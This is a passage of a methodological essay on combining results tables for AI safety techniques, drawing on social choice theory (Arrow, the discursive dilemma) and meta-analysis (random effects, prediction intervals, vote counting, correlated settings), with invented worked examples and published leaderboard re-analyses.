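A developer choosing a technique usually has more than one results table, and may also have attacks by hired testers, studies of how the technique works, and reports of incidents in use. Stegenga argues that combining different sources of evidence faces the same difficulty as combining votes. Competing hypotheses can be ranked by how well each source supports them. For example, scientists might use patterns of infection, animal experiments, mathematical models and clinical experience to decide whether influenza spreads by contact, by large droplets or through the air. With at least three hypotheses and two sources, no method of combining the rankings can always produce an overall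 ranking while satisfying unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship.

Stegenga defends the use of rankings because scientists often can't say how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, only that it supports one more than another. He also defends requiring a method to handle every combination of rankings, since a method that can't might fail on the evidence that actually arrives. He is less strict about unanimity. Suppose two doctors each report giving the same patient a different helpful drug. Each report alone favours survival, but the drugs are lethal in combination, so the two reports together favour death.

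In *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, Lehtinen (2013) objects that evidence differs from votes. Voters get equal weight because they have equal rights, which sources of evidence lack. Someone who includes a source has already judged it relevant and usually knows something about its reliability. Lehtinen considers it unreasonable to discard this knowledge, or to reduce measured quantities to rankings because another source provides only rankings.

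Lehtinen illustrates the point with three sources that give scores to three hypotheses, x, y and z.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

The rankings form a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two sources to one. But if the sources deserve equal weight, the totals are 1.1 for x, 1.9 for y and 1.3 for z, so y has the most support. Now suppose that source 3 turns out to be extremely reliable and the others unreliable, so that the weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The total for z is then 0.03 + 1 = 1.03, and the total for x is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The total for y is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. (Lehtinen prints 0.1 for y. The order is z, x, y either way, but x and y are almost level.)

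Choosing between y and z also doesn't require exact weights. If source 3 has a weight of 1 and the other two each have a weight of w, y scores 1.9w and z scores 0.3w + 1, so y leads when w is above 0.625. A rough judgement that the sources are about equally reliable, or that source 3 is far better, is enough to choose between them.

Lehtinen also argues that the theorem matters in practice only if the rankings contain a cycle. Without one, pairwise majority gives an order and meets the other conditions. A scientist can check for a cycle and re-examine the sources, while election officials can't normally rerun a vote. If nothing is known about how the sources compare, Lehtinen recommends not combining them.

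This reply is persuasive for someone studying a finished results table, which normally includes the scores and a description of each setting. It is less persuasive for a public leaderboard, whose organisers have to fix a rule before they know which techniques will enter. Stegenga's concern also still applies to very different kinds of evidence. A benchmark score and a study of a technique's mechanism have no common scale, even if we know that both are relevant.

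### Comparing the size of failures

Okasha applies Arrow's theorem to a problem raised by the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and can reasonably weight these criteria differently. This leaves many acceptable ways of choosing a theory and no single correct one. But if each criterion ranks the theories as a voter ranks candidates, Arrow's theorem implies that there is no acceptable way to choose.

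Okasha's preferred escape comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who let the rule use scores instead of rankings. This escape requires some way of comparing scores across settings. Suppose we know that technique A's lead over B in one setting is twice its lead over C there, but can't compare leads in different settings. The impossibility remains, because we still can't tell whether a gain in one setting outweighs a loss in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Sen's view that such comparisons may be justified, and even necessary, when a planner is evaluating options and not just counting votes. Choosing a safety technique is an evaluation of this kind.

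Okasha points out that a modest kind of comparison is enough. If scores are never negative and have a true zero, we can compare percentage changes across settings, even if each setting has its own unit. Failure rates fit this description. In the first section's table, technique B's failure rate is 5% to 17% lower than A's in the text columns and 95% higher with images. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n rates and takes the nth root, combines such changes. It gives 19.95 for A and 20.45 for B, so A is slightly better. This order depends only on the scores of A and B, and multiplying all the rates in one column by a constant doesn't change it.

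That stability is also a weakness. If failures with images became ten times as harmful, both techniques' harm in that column would rise tenfold, and the geometric mean would still rank them the same way. A technique with no failures in one small setting would also get a geometric mean of zero, however badly it did elsewhere. A developer who wants to reduce total harm needs a weighted sum. With a weight of 1 on each text column and w on the image column, A's total is 79 + 21w and B's is 69 + 41w, so A is better only if w is above 0.5.

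We can compare the harm that failure rates represent only if we know how to weight them. The harm from a setting depends on how many requests of that kind users make, how often the technique fails on them, and how much damage each failure does. A results table gives only the failure rate, often for prompts that researchers chose because they were difficult. A 1% failure rate on requests for insults does not pose the same risk as a 1% failure rate on requests for help with a biological weapon. Okasha similarly distinguishes between numbers that are comparable in the technical sense and comparisons that have any purpose.

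The rates are most comparable when the settings share a definition of failure, a grader and a type of harm, and differ only in the model. They are least comparable when one column measures dangerous answers and another measures refusals of harmless requests.

A coarser method may be easier to defend. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging all the options with one shared set of grades. For safety techniques, the grades could be "within tolerance" and "above tolerance". Each technique's grade would then depend only on its own failures, as an adequacy claim requires. The developer would still have to compare harms when choosing the tolerance for each setting.

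When scores are comparable, many rules are acceptable, so Kuhn's problem returns. In the invented table, the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the worst column score all rank technique A first, but a weighted sum can rank B first. Arrow's theorem doesn't help to choose among these rules.

### Rankings with a pattern

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to drop universal domain. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this condition is unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics behave in systematic ways and some combinations of rankings may never occur. They describe three patterns under which pairwise majority meets Arrow's other four conditions.

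The first is single-peakedness, the arrangement along a line described earlier, in which each setting has one best point. For example, three versions of a filter might differ only in strictness. A test of harmful answers could favour the strictest version, a test of wrongly refused requests the most lenient, and a combined test the middle one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting can't produce a cycle in this case if the number of voters is odd, because the middle voter's best point always wins. Against any option to its left, it has the support of the middle voter and everyone whose best point is further right, which is a majority. The same holds in the other direction.

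As an example, Gordienko and colleagues rank three older OpenAI models on Human Aging, a subject in a large set of exam questions for language models. They rank the models by the accuracy, speed and brevity of their answers.

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

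Each of the three metrics ranks a different model first. But the rankings are single-peaked if the models are lined up with GPT-4-0613 in the middle, and that model beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. GPT-3.5 comes second, also by two metrics to one.

*Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) points out that no line fits the three-setting cycle. With three options, the one in the middle of the line can never come last, but in the cycle every option comes last once. The number of voters, here the settings, must also be odd to guarantee a consistent ranking. Suppose there are only two settings, one with the order B, A, C and the other with A, C, B. These orders are single-peaked with A in the middle, but B ties with both A and C while A beats C twice, so the result is not a consistent ranking.

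The second pattern is group separability, which the economist Ken-ichi Inada studied in the 1960s. It requires that any set of techniques can be split into two groups so that, in each setting, every technique in one group does better than every technique in the other. Suppose a table compares two text filters with a training technique, and both filters do better than the training technique in every text setting and worse in every image setting. The training technique then always comes first or last. Over an odd number of settings, it either beats both filters in most settings or loses to both in most settings, so a cycle is impossible.

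The third pattern is near-consensus, in which the orders in any two settings differ on at most one pair of techniques. Gordienko and colleagues prove that this must always be the same pair, and that the two techniques must be next to each other in the order. A majority can therefore swap or tie those two but can't create a cycle, even with an even number of settings. This pattern is likely when several metrics measure nearly the same thing, and the ranking is then consistent partly because the extra metrics add little information.

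These patterns also strengthen the case for majority rule. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if any voting rule meets six conditions on a restricted set of rankings, majority rule is the only one that does. The conditions include unanimity, independence and equal treatment of voters and options.

Philosophers disagree about whether similar limits apply to scientific evidence. Stegenga finds it hard to imagine a reason to restrict the possible rankings except to avoid the theorem. But *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice* (2020) argues that the rankings a reasonable method has to handle are limited because evidence always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions. A benchmark likewise tests a technique together with a grader and a set of prompts.

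Showing that some rankings are impossible is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem, however. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that some criteria have a fixed ranking. If Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's, for instance, no observation could have changed that. But Arrow's other conditions conflict on many restricted sets of rankings. The economist John Weymark examined a case with one fixed and one variable criterion, neither with ties. All the conditions can be met in that case, but in every group of three options, a single criterion decides at least one pair.

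For a finished results table, it is simpler to check directly for a cycle, because majority rule can give a consistent order even when none of the three patterns holds. The patterns are more useful for predicting whether the order will stay consistent as researchers add settings. A reason to expect a pattern, such as filters that differ only in strictness, supports that prediction better than a fit to the first few settings.

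### When each property holds in most settings but both together do not

Combining results can go wrong even when there is only one technique. List and Pettit give the example of a court with three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant's actions would have broken such a contract. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges conclude that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

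A safety technique can produce the same pattern. Suppose a steering method works in settings 1 and 2 and has no side effects in settings 2 and 3.

| | Effective | Free of side effects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Setting 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An author could truthfully write that the method is effective in most settings and free of side effects in most settings. A reader would probably conclude that it usually works without side effects, but that is true in only one of the three settings.

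List and Pettit proved that this flaw extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always give complete and consistent verdicts if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, gives everyone equal weight, and decides each statement only from the individual judgements of that statement, in the same way for every statement. Because the theorem concerns connected statements rather than competing options, limiting a paper to one technique and one baseline doesn't avoid it. It affects adequacy claims as well as superiority claims, since a technique usually has to meet several requirements at once.

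If one property holds in a share p of the settings and another in a share q, both hold together in at least p + q − 1 of them. Two properties that each hold in 80% of settings might therefore hold together in only 60%, and five such properties might never all hold in the same setting. The same lower limit applies to chained comparisons because, as List and Pettit show, a voting cycle can itself be described as a discursive dilemma about the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C".

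List and Pettit describe two ways to avoid the inconsistency. The court can vote on the contract and the breach and deduce its verdict from those votes, which makes the defendant liable, or it can vote directly on liability, which clears the defendant. Neither is right for every purpose. For a safety technique, there is a good reason to check whether all the requirements hold in each setting and then count the settings where they do. A user meets the technique's benefits and side effects in the same setting, so a lack of side effects in setting 3 doesn't help someone in setting 1. Readers need both results for every setting to do this count, so papers that report only separate averages for effectiveness and side effects don't give them enough information.

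## How much a technique's benefit varies between settings

Voting rules rank techniques, but they don't estimate how much a technique helps or how much that benefit would change in an untested setting. Medical statisticians face the same problem when trials of one treatment in different hospitals give different results. They use meta-analysis, which averages the effects found in separate studies and can also measure how much the true effects differ between studies. The same calculations work for a results table if each setting counts as a study.

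### The random-effects model

Suppose researchers test a steering method in ten settings and measure how many percentage points it takes off the rate of harmful outputs. In this invented example, the reductions are 12, 9, 15, 3, 8, 18, 1, 11, 6 and 7 points. Each has a standard error of 2 points, meaning that the random choice of prompts typically moves the result about 2 points away from the true benefit. If harmful outputs fall from around 40% to 30%, a standard error of 2 points requires about 1,100 prompts with the method and another 1,100 without it.

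The random-effects model treats each result as a sum of three parts:

observed benefit = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average benefit over all settings of this kind, u is the true benefit in one setting minus that average, and e is noise. The standard deviation of u, τ (tau), measures heterogeneity, the real variation in benefit between settings. Analysts usually assume u is normally distributed.

Cochran's Q tests whether noise alone could explain the differences between the results:

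Q = the sum of (result − mean)² / (standard error)²

The mean of the ten results is 9. Their squared differences from it add up to 244, and dividing by 2² gives a Q of 61. If the true benefit were the same everywhere, Q would average 9, one less than the number of settings, and would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. The benefit therefore does vary. To find out by how much, we subtract the noise from the observed variance. The ten results have a variance of 244/9, or 27.1, and noise contributes 2², or 4. That leaves 23.1, and its square root gives a τ of 4.8 points. (This shortcut works because the standard errors are equal. Otherwise software gives the more precise results more weight.)

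The standard error of the mean is √(27.1/10), or 1.65, so the 95% confidence interval for the average benefit is about 5.3 to 12.7 points. A fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that τ is zero, would give a narrower interval of 7.8 to 10.2. Medical researchers have often made this assumption without good reason. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews of medical evidence that had not used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the effects potentially varied moderately or greatly.

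Even the wider interval describes only the average. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, warn that people commonly mistake it for a description of the spread. With hundreds of settings, the interval would become very narrow however much the benefit varied. Someone about to use the method in a new setting needs the prediction interval:

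mean ± t × √(τ² + (standard error of the mean)²)

For ten settings, the multiplier t is 2.26 and the interval is about −2.5 to 20.5 points. An older version of the formula uses a slightly larger multiplier and gives −2.7 to 20.7.

The method has won in all ten settings, but under the model there is still a roughly 6% chance that it will increase harmful outputs in the next one. If a product needs a reduction of at least 5 points, the chance that the method will fall short in that setting is about 23%.

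These figures are rough because ten settings don't determine τ precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.0 to 9.3. The method would do harm in about 0.1% of settings if τ were at the lower end, and in about 17% if it were at the upper end. Deeks and colleagues add that prediction intervals depend strongly on the assumption of a normal distribution and can be badly wrong when there are few studies, so they encourage using them only with about five or more studies. A normal curve would describe technique B in the first invented table poorly, because its benefits form two clusters, one for text and one for images, with none near the average.

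### Why I² does not measure spread

Researchers often report heterogeneity as I², the share of the variation in the results that noise doesn't explain. With k settings, the formula is

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

In the example, I² is 52/61, or 85%. I² depends as much on how many prompts the researchers used as on how much the benefit varies between settings. If τ stays at 4.8 and the researchers use about 18,000 prompts for each rate, the standard error falls to 0.5 and I² rises to 99%. With only 180 prompts for each rate, the standard error is 5 and I² is about 48%, even though the benefit varies by the same amount in all three cases.

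A very reliable method can also have an I² of 85%. Suppose the average benefit is 9 points, τ is 0.48 and each standard error is 0.2. The prediction interval is then 7.9 to 10.1 points, so the method helps by nearly the same amount everywhere. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* uses exam marks to explain the problem. To learn how much students' marks vary, a teacher needs the standard deviation or the range that covers most students. Only τ and the prediction interval give this information about a technique.

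Large test sets almost guarantee a high I². In *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025) pooled 195 accuracy scores from 20 studies of programs that classify the sentiment of tweets. They attributed 71% of the variation to differences between studies and 29% to differences within them, leaving almost nothing for sampling noise. Those percentages don't show whether the scores differed by two points or by forty.

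*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, found an average effect on learning of 0.52 on a standardised scale, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.72. But the effects had a standard deviation of 0.42 between studies and another 0.39 between results within a study. If both follow normal distributions, the true effect behind a new result from a new study would probably lie between about −0.6 and 1.7, a much wider range than the interval for the average. The chance that it is negative would be nearly one in five.

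### What a count of wins supports

Many papers report wins without standard errors, so nobody can fit this model to them, but a win count still supports a limited conclusion. If a technique wins in a share p of all settings, the chance that it wins in all of ten randomly chosen settings is p¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.74. Ten wins out of ten therefore give 95% confidence that the technique wins in at least 74% of settings. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 wins out of 59.

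The bound holds only if the settings are a random sample of those the claim is about. But researchers tend to use models they can run and benchmarks that already exist, and some choose settings that favor their technique. The calculation also counts every measured win as real. The steering method's 1-point win has a standard error of 2, so the true benefit in that setting may well be negative.

A win count is also less informative than the random-effects model. The model estimated about a 6% chance of harm in the next setting, while ten wins alone can't rule out a 26% chance. The model's figure is lower because it uses the size of the wins and assumes a normal distribution. An analyst who doubts that assumption should give more weight to the win count's weaker bound.

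Counting only statistically significant wins, which Demšar also rejected, is worse than counting all wins. Meta-analysts call this vote counting, and McKenzie and Brennan's *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (2024), another chapter of Cochrane's handbook, classifies it as "unacceptable". With standard errors of 2, eight of the steering method's ten wins are significant. If each rate were measured on 180 prompts instead of 1,100, the standard errors would be 5 and only four of the same ten wins would be significant. An author might then write that the evidence was mixed, although the average benefit would still be 9 points, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 12.7.

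More settings can make this mistake more likely. Suppose a technique helps everywhere, but each test is so small that it has only a 40% chance of reaching significance. The chance that most tests are significant is 17% with ten settings and under 2% with a hundred, because the share of significant results settles near 40%. McKenzie and Brennan cite a proof by Hedges and Vevea that the power of vote counting usually approaches zero as studies accumulate.

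McKenzie and Brennan do accept counting every result by its direction, whether or not it is significant, when studies report nothing else. By the sign test described earlier, ten wins in ten would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. This is strong evidence that the technique does something, but it doesn't show how much. They also point out that authors count votes without noticing, in phrases such as "most studies found", and readers then can't tell which rule those authors used.

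### Better somewhere, in several settings, or everywhere

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows how to use a p-value from each dataset to test whether one program is better than another in at least one of N datasets, in at least u of them, or in all N. To test whether it is better in at least u, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, take the one in position u, and multiply it by N − u + 1. The claim passes if the product is no more than 0.05. This Bonferroni version of the test is valid however the datasets depend on one another.

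For the steering method, the one-sided p-values in the two weakest settings are 0.07 and 0.31, and the next weakest is 0.0013.

| Claim about the ten settings | Adjusted p-value | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Better in at least one | Far below 0.001 | Yes |
| Better in at least eight | 0.0013 × 3 = 0.004 | Yes |
| Better in at least nine | 0.07 × 2 = 0.13 | No |
| Better in all ten | 0.31 × 1 = 0.31 | No |

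Ten wins therefore establish a real benefit in at least eight of the ten settings.

The test for "better everywhere" is an intersection-union test. It requires a significant result in every setting, so its outcome depends only on the largest p-value. It needs no correction for the number of tests, because if the technique is no better in some setting, a false claim of universal success requires a false positive in that setting, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The method has low power, since one small or unlucky test can prevent a true claim from being confirmed.

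When datasets are independent, Dror and colleagues recommend Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together so that weak evidence from several datasets can add up. In one of their examples, the program Mate analyses the grammar of sentences better than its rival Redshift in all seven kinds of text, from news to telephone conversations, but only two of the differences are significant on their own. Fisher's method supports the claim that Mate is better in at least five of the seven, while the Bonferroni version only supports the claim that it is better in at least one.

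Fisher's method becomes unreliable when datasets depend on one another. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets on which two programs were equally good. With independent datasets, Fisher's method wrongly found a difference in 2% of the simulations. When about two thirds of the datasets were moderately correlated, this rose to 23%, while the Bonferroni version stayed below 5%. Counting the significant datasets gave a false positive about 95% of the time, with or without the correlation.

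The p-values must also come from one-sided tests. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, and Fisher's method gave an estimate of 16 languages in which the programs differ. But MIMICK, the newer program, scored higher in only 13. The test behind these p-values detects a difference in either direction, so the estimate includes some languages where MIMICK is worse. With a safety technique, this error would count settings where the technique does harm as successes.

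None of these tests covers a setting outside the table. They also discard the size of the benefit, which is one reason Gelman and O'Rourke (2024), in *Statistics as a social activity*, object to summarising each small piece of data by a p-value. Gelman and O'Rourke would rather model the raw data from all the studies together, which lets researchers check the model's assumptions as well as its conclusions.

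### When settings are not independent

Like the jury argument, all these calculations overstate the evidence if the settings are correlated. Suppose researchers test a technique on twelve models, four from each of three families, and the benefits within a family have a correlation of 0.8. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation

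Here it is 1 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.4. Dividing the twelve models by 3.4 gives an effective sample of about 3.5. Testing many more models from the same families would hardly help, because the effective sample could never exceed 3/0.8, or 3.75. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of language models that judge answers. If the judges' errors are positively correlated, a larger panel adds only a limited amount of independent evidence.

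*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models that shared a developer or a basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A set made up of each company's best model may therefore be less varied than it appears.

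*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models that handle both images and text. The correlation between two models' results on individual questions averaged 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. The paper estimated that the 17 models together provided less information than three independent models would. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages provided about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations.

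Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These studies measure errors in answers, not the benefits of a safety technique, and benefits may be correlated differently from errors. A benefit is the difference between two scores for one model, so subtraction removes much of the difficulty that all models share. But a technique could exploit a feature of one family's training and help every member of that family equally. Testing several models in each of several families would let researchers estimate the correlation of benefits directly. Until someone has done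 this for a given technique, it is safer to count families than models.

Repeated runs create the same problem on a smaller scale. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, tested two ways of giving a language model comments on a program. Each model received 36 tasks, repeated 13 times under each condition. The paired differences in one model's answer length had a correlation of 0.78 within a task, so its 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. Lamberti therefore averaged the repeats and treated each task as one observation.

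### Crossed models and concepts

Researchers often build a results table by testing every model on every target concept. In such a table, two settings can be related because they share a model or because they share a concept, and a single design effect doesn't capture both. A multilevel model gives each source of variation its own term:

observed benefit = μ + model effect + concept effect + interaction + noise

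The model effect is large if a technique helps some models more than others, whatever the concept. The concept effect is large if the technique works better against some concepts than others, such as instructions for weapons rather than insults. The interaction covers combinations of model and concept that do better or worse than those two effects predict. Analysts can add another term for each model's family.

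This breakdown shows which additional tests would be most useful. Suppose the standard deviation of the benefit is 4 points between models, 3 between concepts, 2 for their interaction, and 2 for noise. The variance of the average benefit is then 16 divided by the number of models, plus 9 divided by the number of concepts, plus 8 divided by the number of settings.

| Models | Concepts | Settings | Standard error of the average |
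|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 1.5 |

Doubling the number of concepts barely makes the average more precise here, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four models. Testing ten models with ten concepts each uses half as many settings as testing four models with fifty, and gives a more precise average. An analyst who treated the original hundred settings as independent would report a standard error of 0.6 instead of 2.1.

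The prediction also depends on whether the model is new. For a new concept on a model that researchers have already tested thoroughly, the benefit would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points around that model's average. If the model were also new, the standard deviation would be about 5.4 points.

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model of this kind to the scores of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between the language models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tests, the interaction between language model and benchmark accounted for 46.3%, more than the language models themselves did, so which one did best depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper concludes that a single average for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

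A statistical model needs one term for how difficult each dataset is and another for how much each method's advantage varies between datasets. The first explains why every method scores badly on a dataset, but not why one method's advantage disappears there. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) therefore include both in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, which compares ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, on 49 datasets. Their model lets each method's performance change with features of the data. Deep-learning methods gained from larger samples but did notably worse on datasets with very many variables, and they question summarizing each method with one overall figure.

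A few studies from 2026 measure how an intervention's effect varies between tasks. One of them, *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, treats each task as a study in a random-effects meta-analysis. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy by 12.8 points on average in economics and raised it by 13.1 points in geoscience. All four models tested on economics lost accuracy. Testing more models on economics alone could have increased confidence that examples do harm, but it would not have revealed the gain in geoscience.

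In Lamberti's experiment, comments attached to specific lines of code shortened the typical answer of one model, Claude Sonnet, by 50.5%. Almost all of the reduction came from the larger programs, where the typical answer was 74.1% shorter, so the overall figure doesn't describe either the larger or the smaller programs well.

When each task has little data, analysts can use partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate towards the average, moving noisy estimates the most. In the ten-setting example, it would raise the 1-point benefit to about 2.2 and lower the 18-point benefit to about 16.7. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this approach because few novices completed the individual laboratory tasks. It estimated that novices with access to a language model were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a 95% interval of 0.69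 to 2.35 and a 78% probability of some improvement. Pooling made this estimate possible, but the interval is still wide because there was so little data.

### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Even if similar settings add little, varied settings do not always confirm a claim more strongly than similar ones. Philosophers of science call the view that they do the variety-of-evidence thesis. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that the thesis can fail, and the journal issue *Evidence amalgamation in the sciences* (Fletcher, Landes and Poellinger, 2019) includes a Bayesian study of its "surprising failures".

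The failures arise when we don't know whether a source of evidence is reliable. Suppose each benchmark has a 20% chance of being reliable. On a reliable benchmark, the technique wins exactly when it works. On an unreliable one, it wins at random 20% of the time, whether or not it works. Two wins on the same benchmark are then about 7.3 times as likely if the technique works as if it doesn't, compared with about 5.1 times for wins on two different benchmarks. Repetition is stronger evidence because an unreliable benchmark would rarely produce two wins in a row, so the second win also makes the benchmark more likely to be reliable.

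Small changes to the assumptions restore the thesis. If an unreliable benchmark produces wins 60% of the time, two different benchmarks give a ratio of 2.0, compared with 1.7 for one benchmark used twice. More importantly, the example assumes that an unreliable benchmark gives a new random result each time, but faults in safety benchmarks usually persist, as with the biased grader described earlier. If the fault persists, a second win on the same benchmark adds nothing and the ratio stays at 2.25, while two different benchmarks still give 5.1.

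Testing a technique in varied settings is usually worthwhile, provided that the variety rules out a possible explanation for the wins. Wins across twelve models scored by one grader are evidence that the technique doesn't depend on a particular model, but its success could still depend on the grader.

### New settings from a different population

A prediction interval covers only new settings of the same kind as the tested ones, so a reader needs to know what population the tested settings came from. Lamberti defines that population unusually clearly, as the R programs that the study's templates could generate, with the same range of sizes and kinds of error. Most safety papers don't describe a population. If the ten settings in the steering example all used English text prompts with small open models, the interval of −2.5 to 20.5 points would not apply to images, other languages or a much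 larger model.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, cite a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which the average effect in meta-analyses was nearly three times as large as in later replications at many laboratories. Babies, for example, prefer the exaggerated speech that adults use with infants. A meta-analysis of 34 published studies put the standardised effect at 0.67, but 67 laboratories that followed a shared plan found 0.35. Journals' preference for positive results probably explains much of the gap, and dropping unfavourable settings from a results table would create a similar one.

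Li and colleagues built prediction intervals that allow for this bias. The correction improved the forecasts, but in a second project, on whether babies prefer helpful characters, even the corrected intervals contained the new results less often than they should have. The researchers suspect that unmeasured differences between laboratories were the cause. Adjusting for features such as the babies' age helped only when those features explained the variation and differed between the new sites. Similarly, a feature that predicts where steering works can narrow a forecast only if researchers have recorded it and tested settings that differ in it.

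Attackers don't choose settings at random. If the steering method's benefit has a mean of 9 points and a τ of 4.8, the weakest of ten random settings has an expected benefit of 1.6 points. On average, an attacker who can try a hundred settings and use the weakest would find one where the method increases harmful outputs by about 3 points.

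## What re-analyses of published leaderboards found

The cycles and reversals in the earlier sections come from small examples built to show what can go wrong. To see how often these problems arise in practice, researchers have re-analysed existing results tables after changing the rule, the entrants or the settings. Nearly all of these tables rank AI models or learning programs, not safety techniques, so applying the findings to safety claims takes some judgement.

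### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

In 2024, Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use the mean win rate. They measured each benchmark's diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is Kendall's W with its scale reversed, so a higher value means more disagreement between settings. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after a change that leaves the original models in the same order in every setting.

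For the benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of a setting's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards the score expected from guessing, which shrinks the gaps between models but should preserve their order. For the win-rate benchmarks, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added others from the remaining four fifths. In both cases, they used a program to search for the changes that disturbed the ranking most.

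More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. When the researchers measured sensitivity as the share of model pairs that swapped order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for the others. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, the search reversed 54% of the pairs and moved one of the 100 models about 85 places. On GLUE, an older set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, it reversed 11% of the pairs, though one of the 87 models still moved about 62 places.

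These are worst cases, so they don't show how much rankings move in ordinary use. The changes to the averaged benchmarks also may not have been trivial. If only 1% of a setting's answers stay correct, the gaps between models shrink to about a hundredth of their size, and the setting loses nearly all its weight in the average. The experiment therefore tested drastic reweighting of the settings. Under milder changes, which left at least 10% of each setting's answers intact, the search could still move some model by between 18% and 71% of the length of the ranking, depending on the benchmark.

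Adding varied settings to a results table therefore makes the overall order depend more on the weight given to each setting, which authors rarely justify. If all the settings rank the techniques the same way, the weights don't affect the order, but the table provides little more information than one of its columns.

### Cycles and reversals on one benchmark

Gordienko and colleagues examined HELM's results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters, and found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The scores below, for three older models on formal logic, produce a cycle.

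| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

When the researchers averaged each model's ranks instead, they found that adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. On world history, they ranked 15 models and then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank for speed without changing GPT-3.5's.

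The count of 51 subjects makes cycles seem more common than they are, because a subject counted if it had even one. With 22 models and six metrics, each subject offers up to 30,800 combinations of three models and three metrics. The researchers also checked 198,702 cases, each with three to nine models and three to six metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65% of them, compared with the 66.64% expected if the metrics had ranked the models at random.

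That average conceals a strong dependence on which metrics vote, as the cases with exactly three metrics show.

| Metrics | Cases with a consistent order |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100% |
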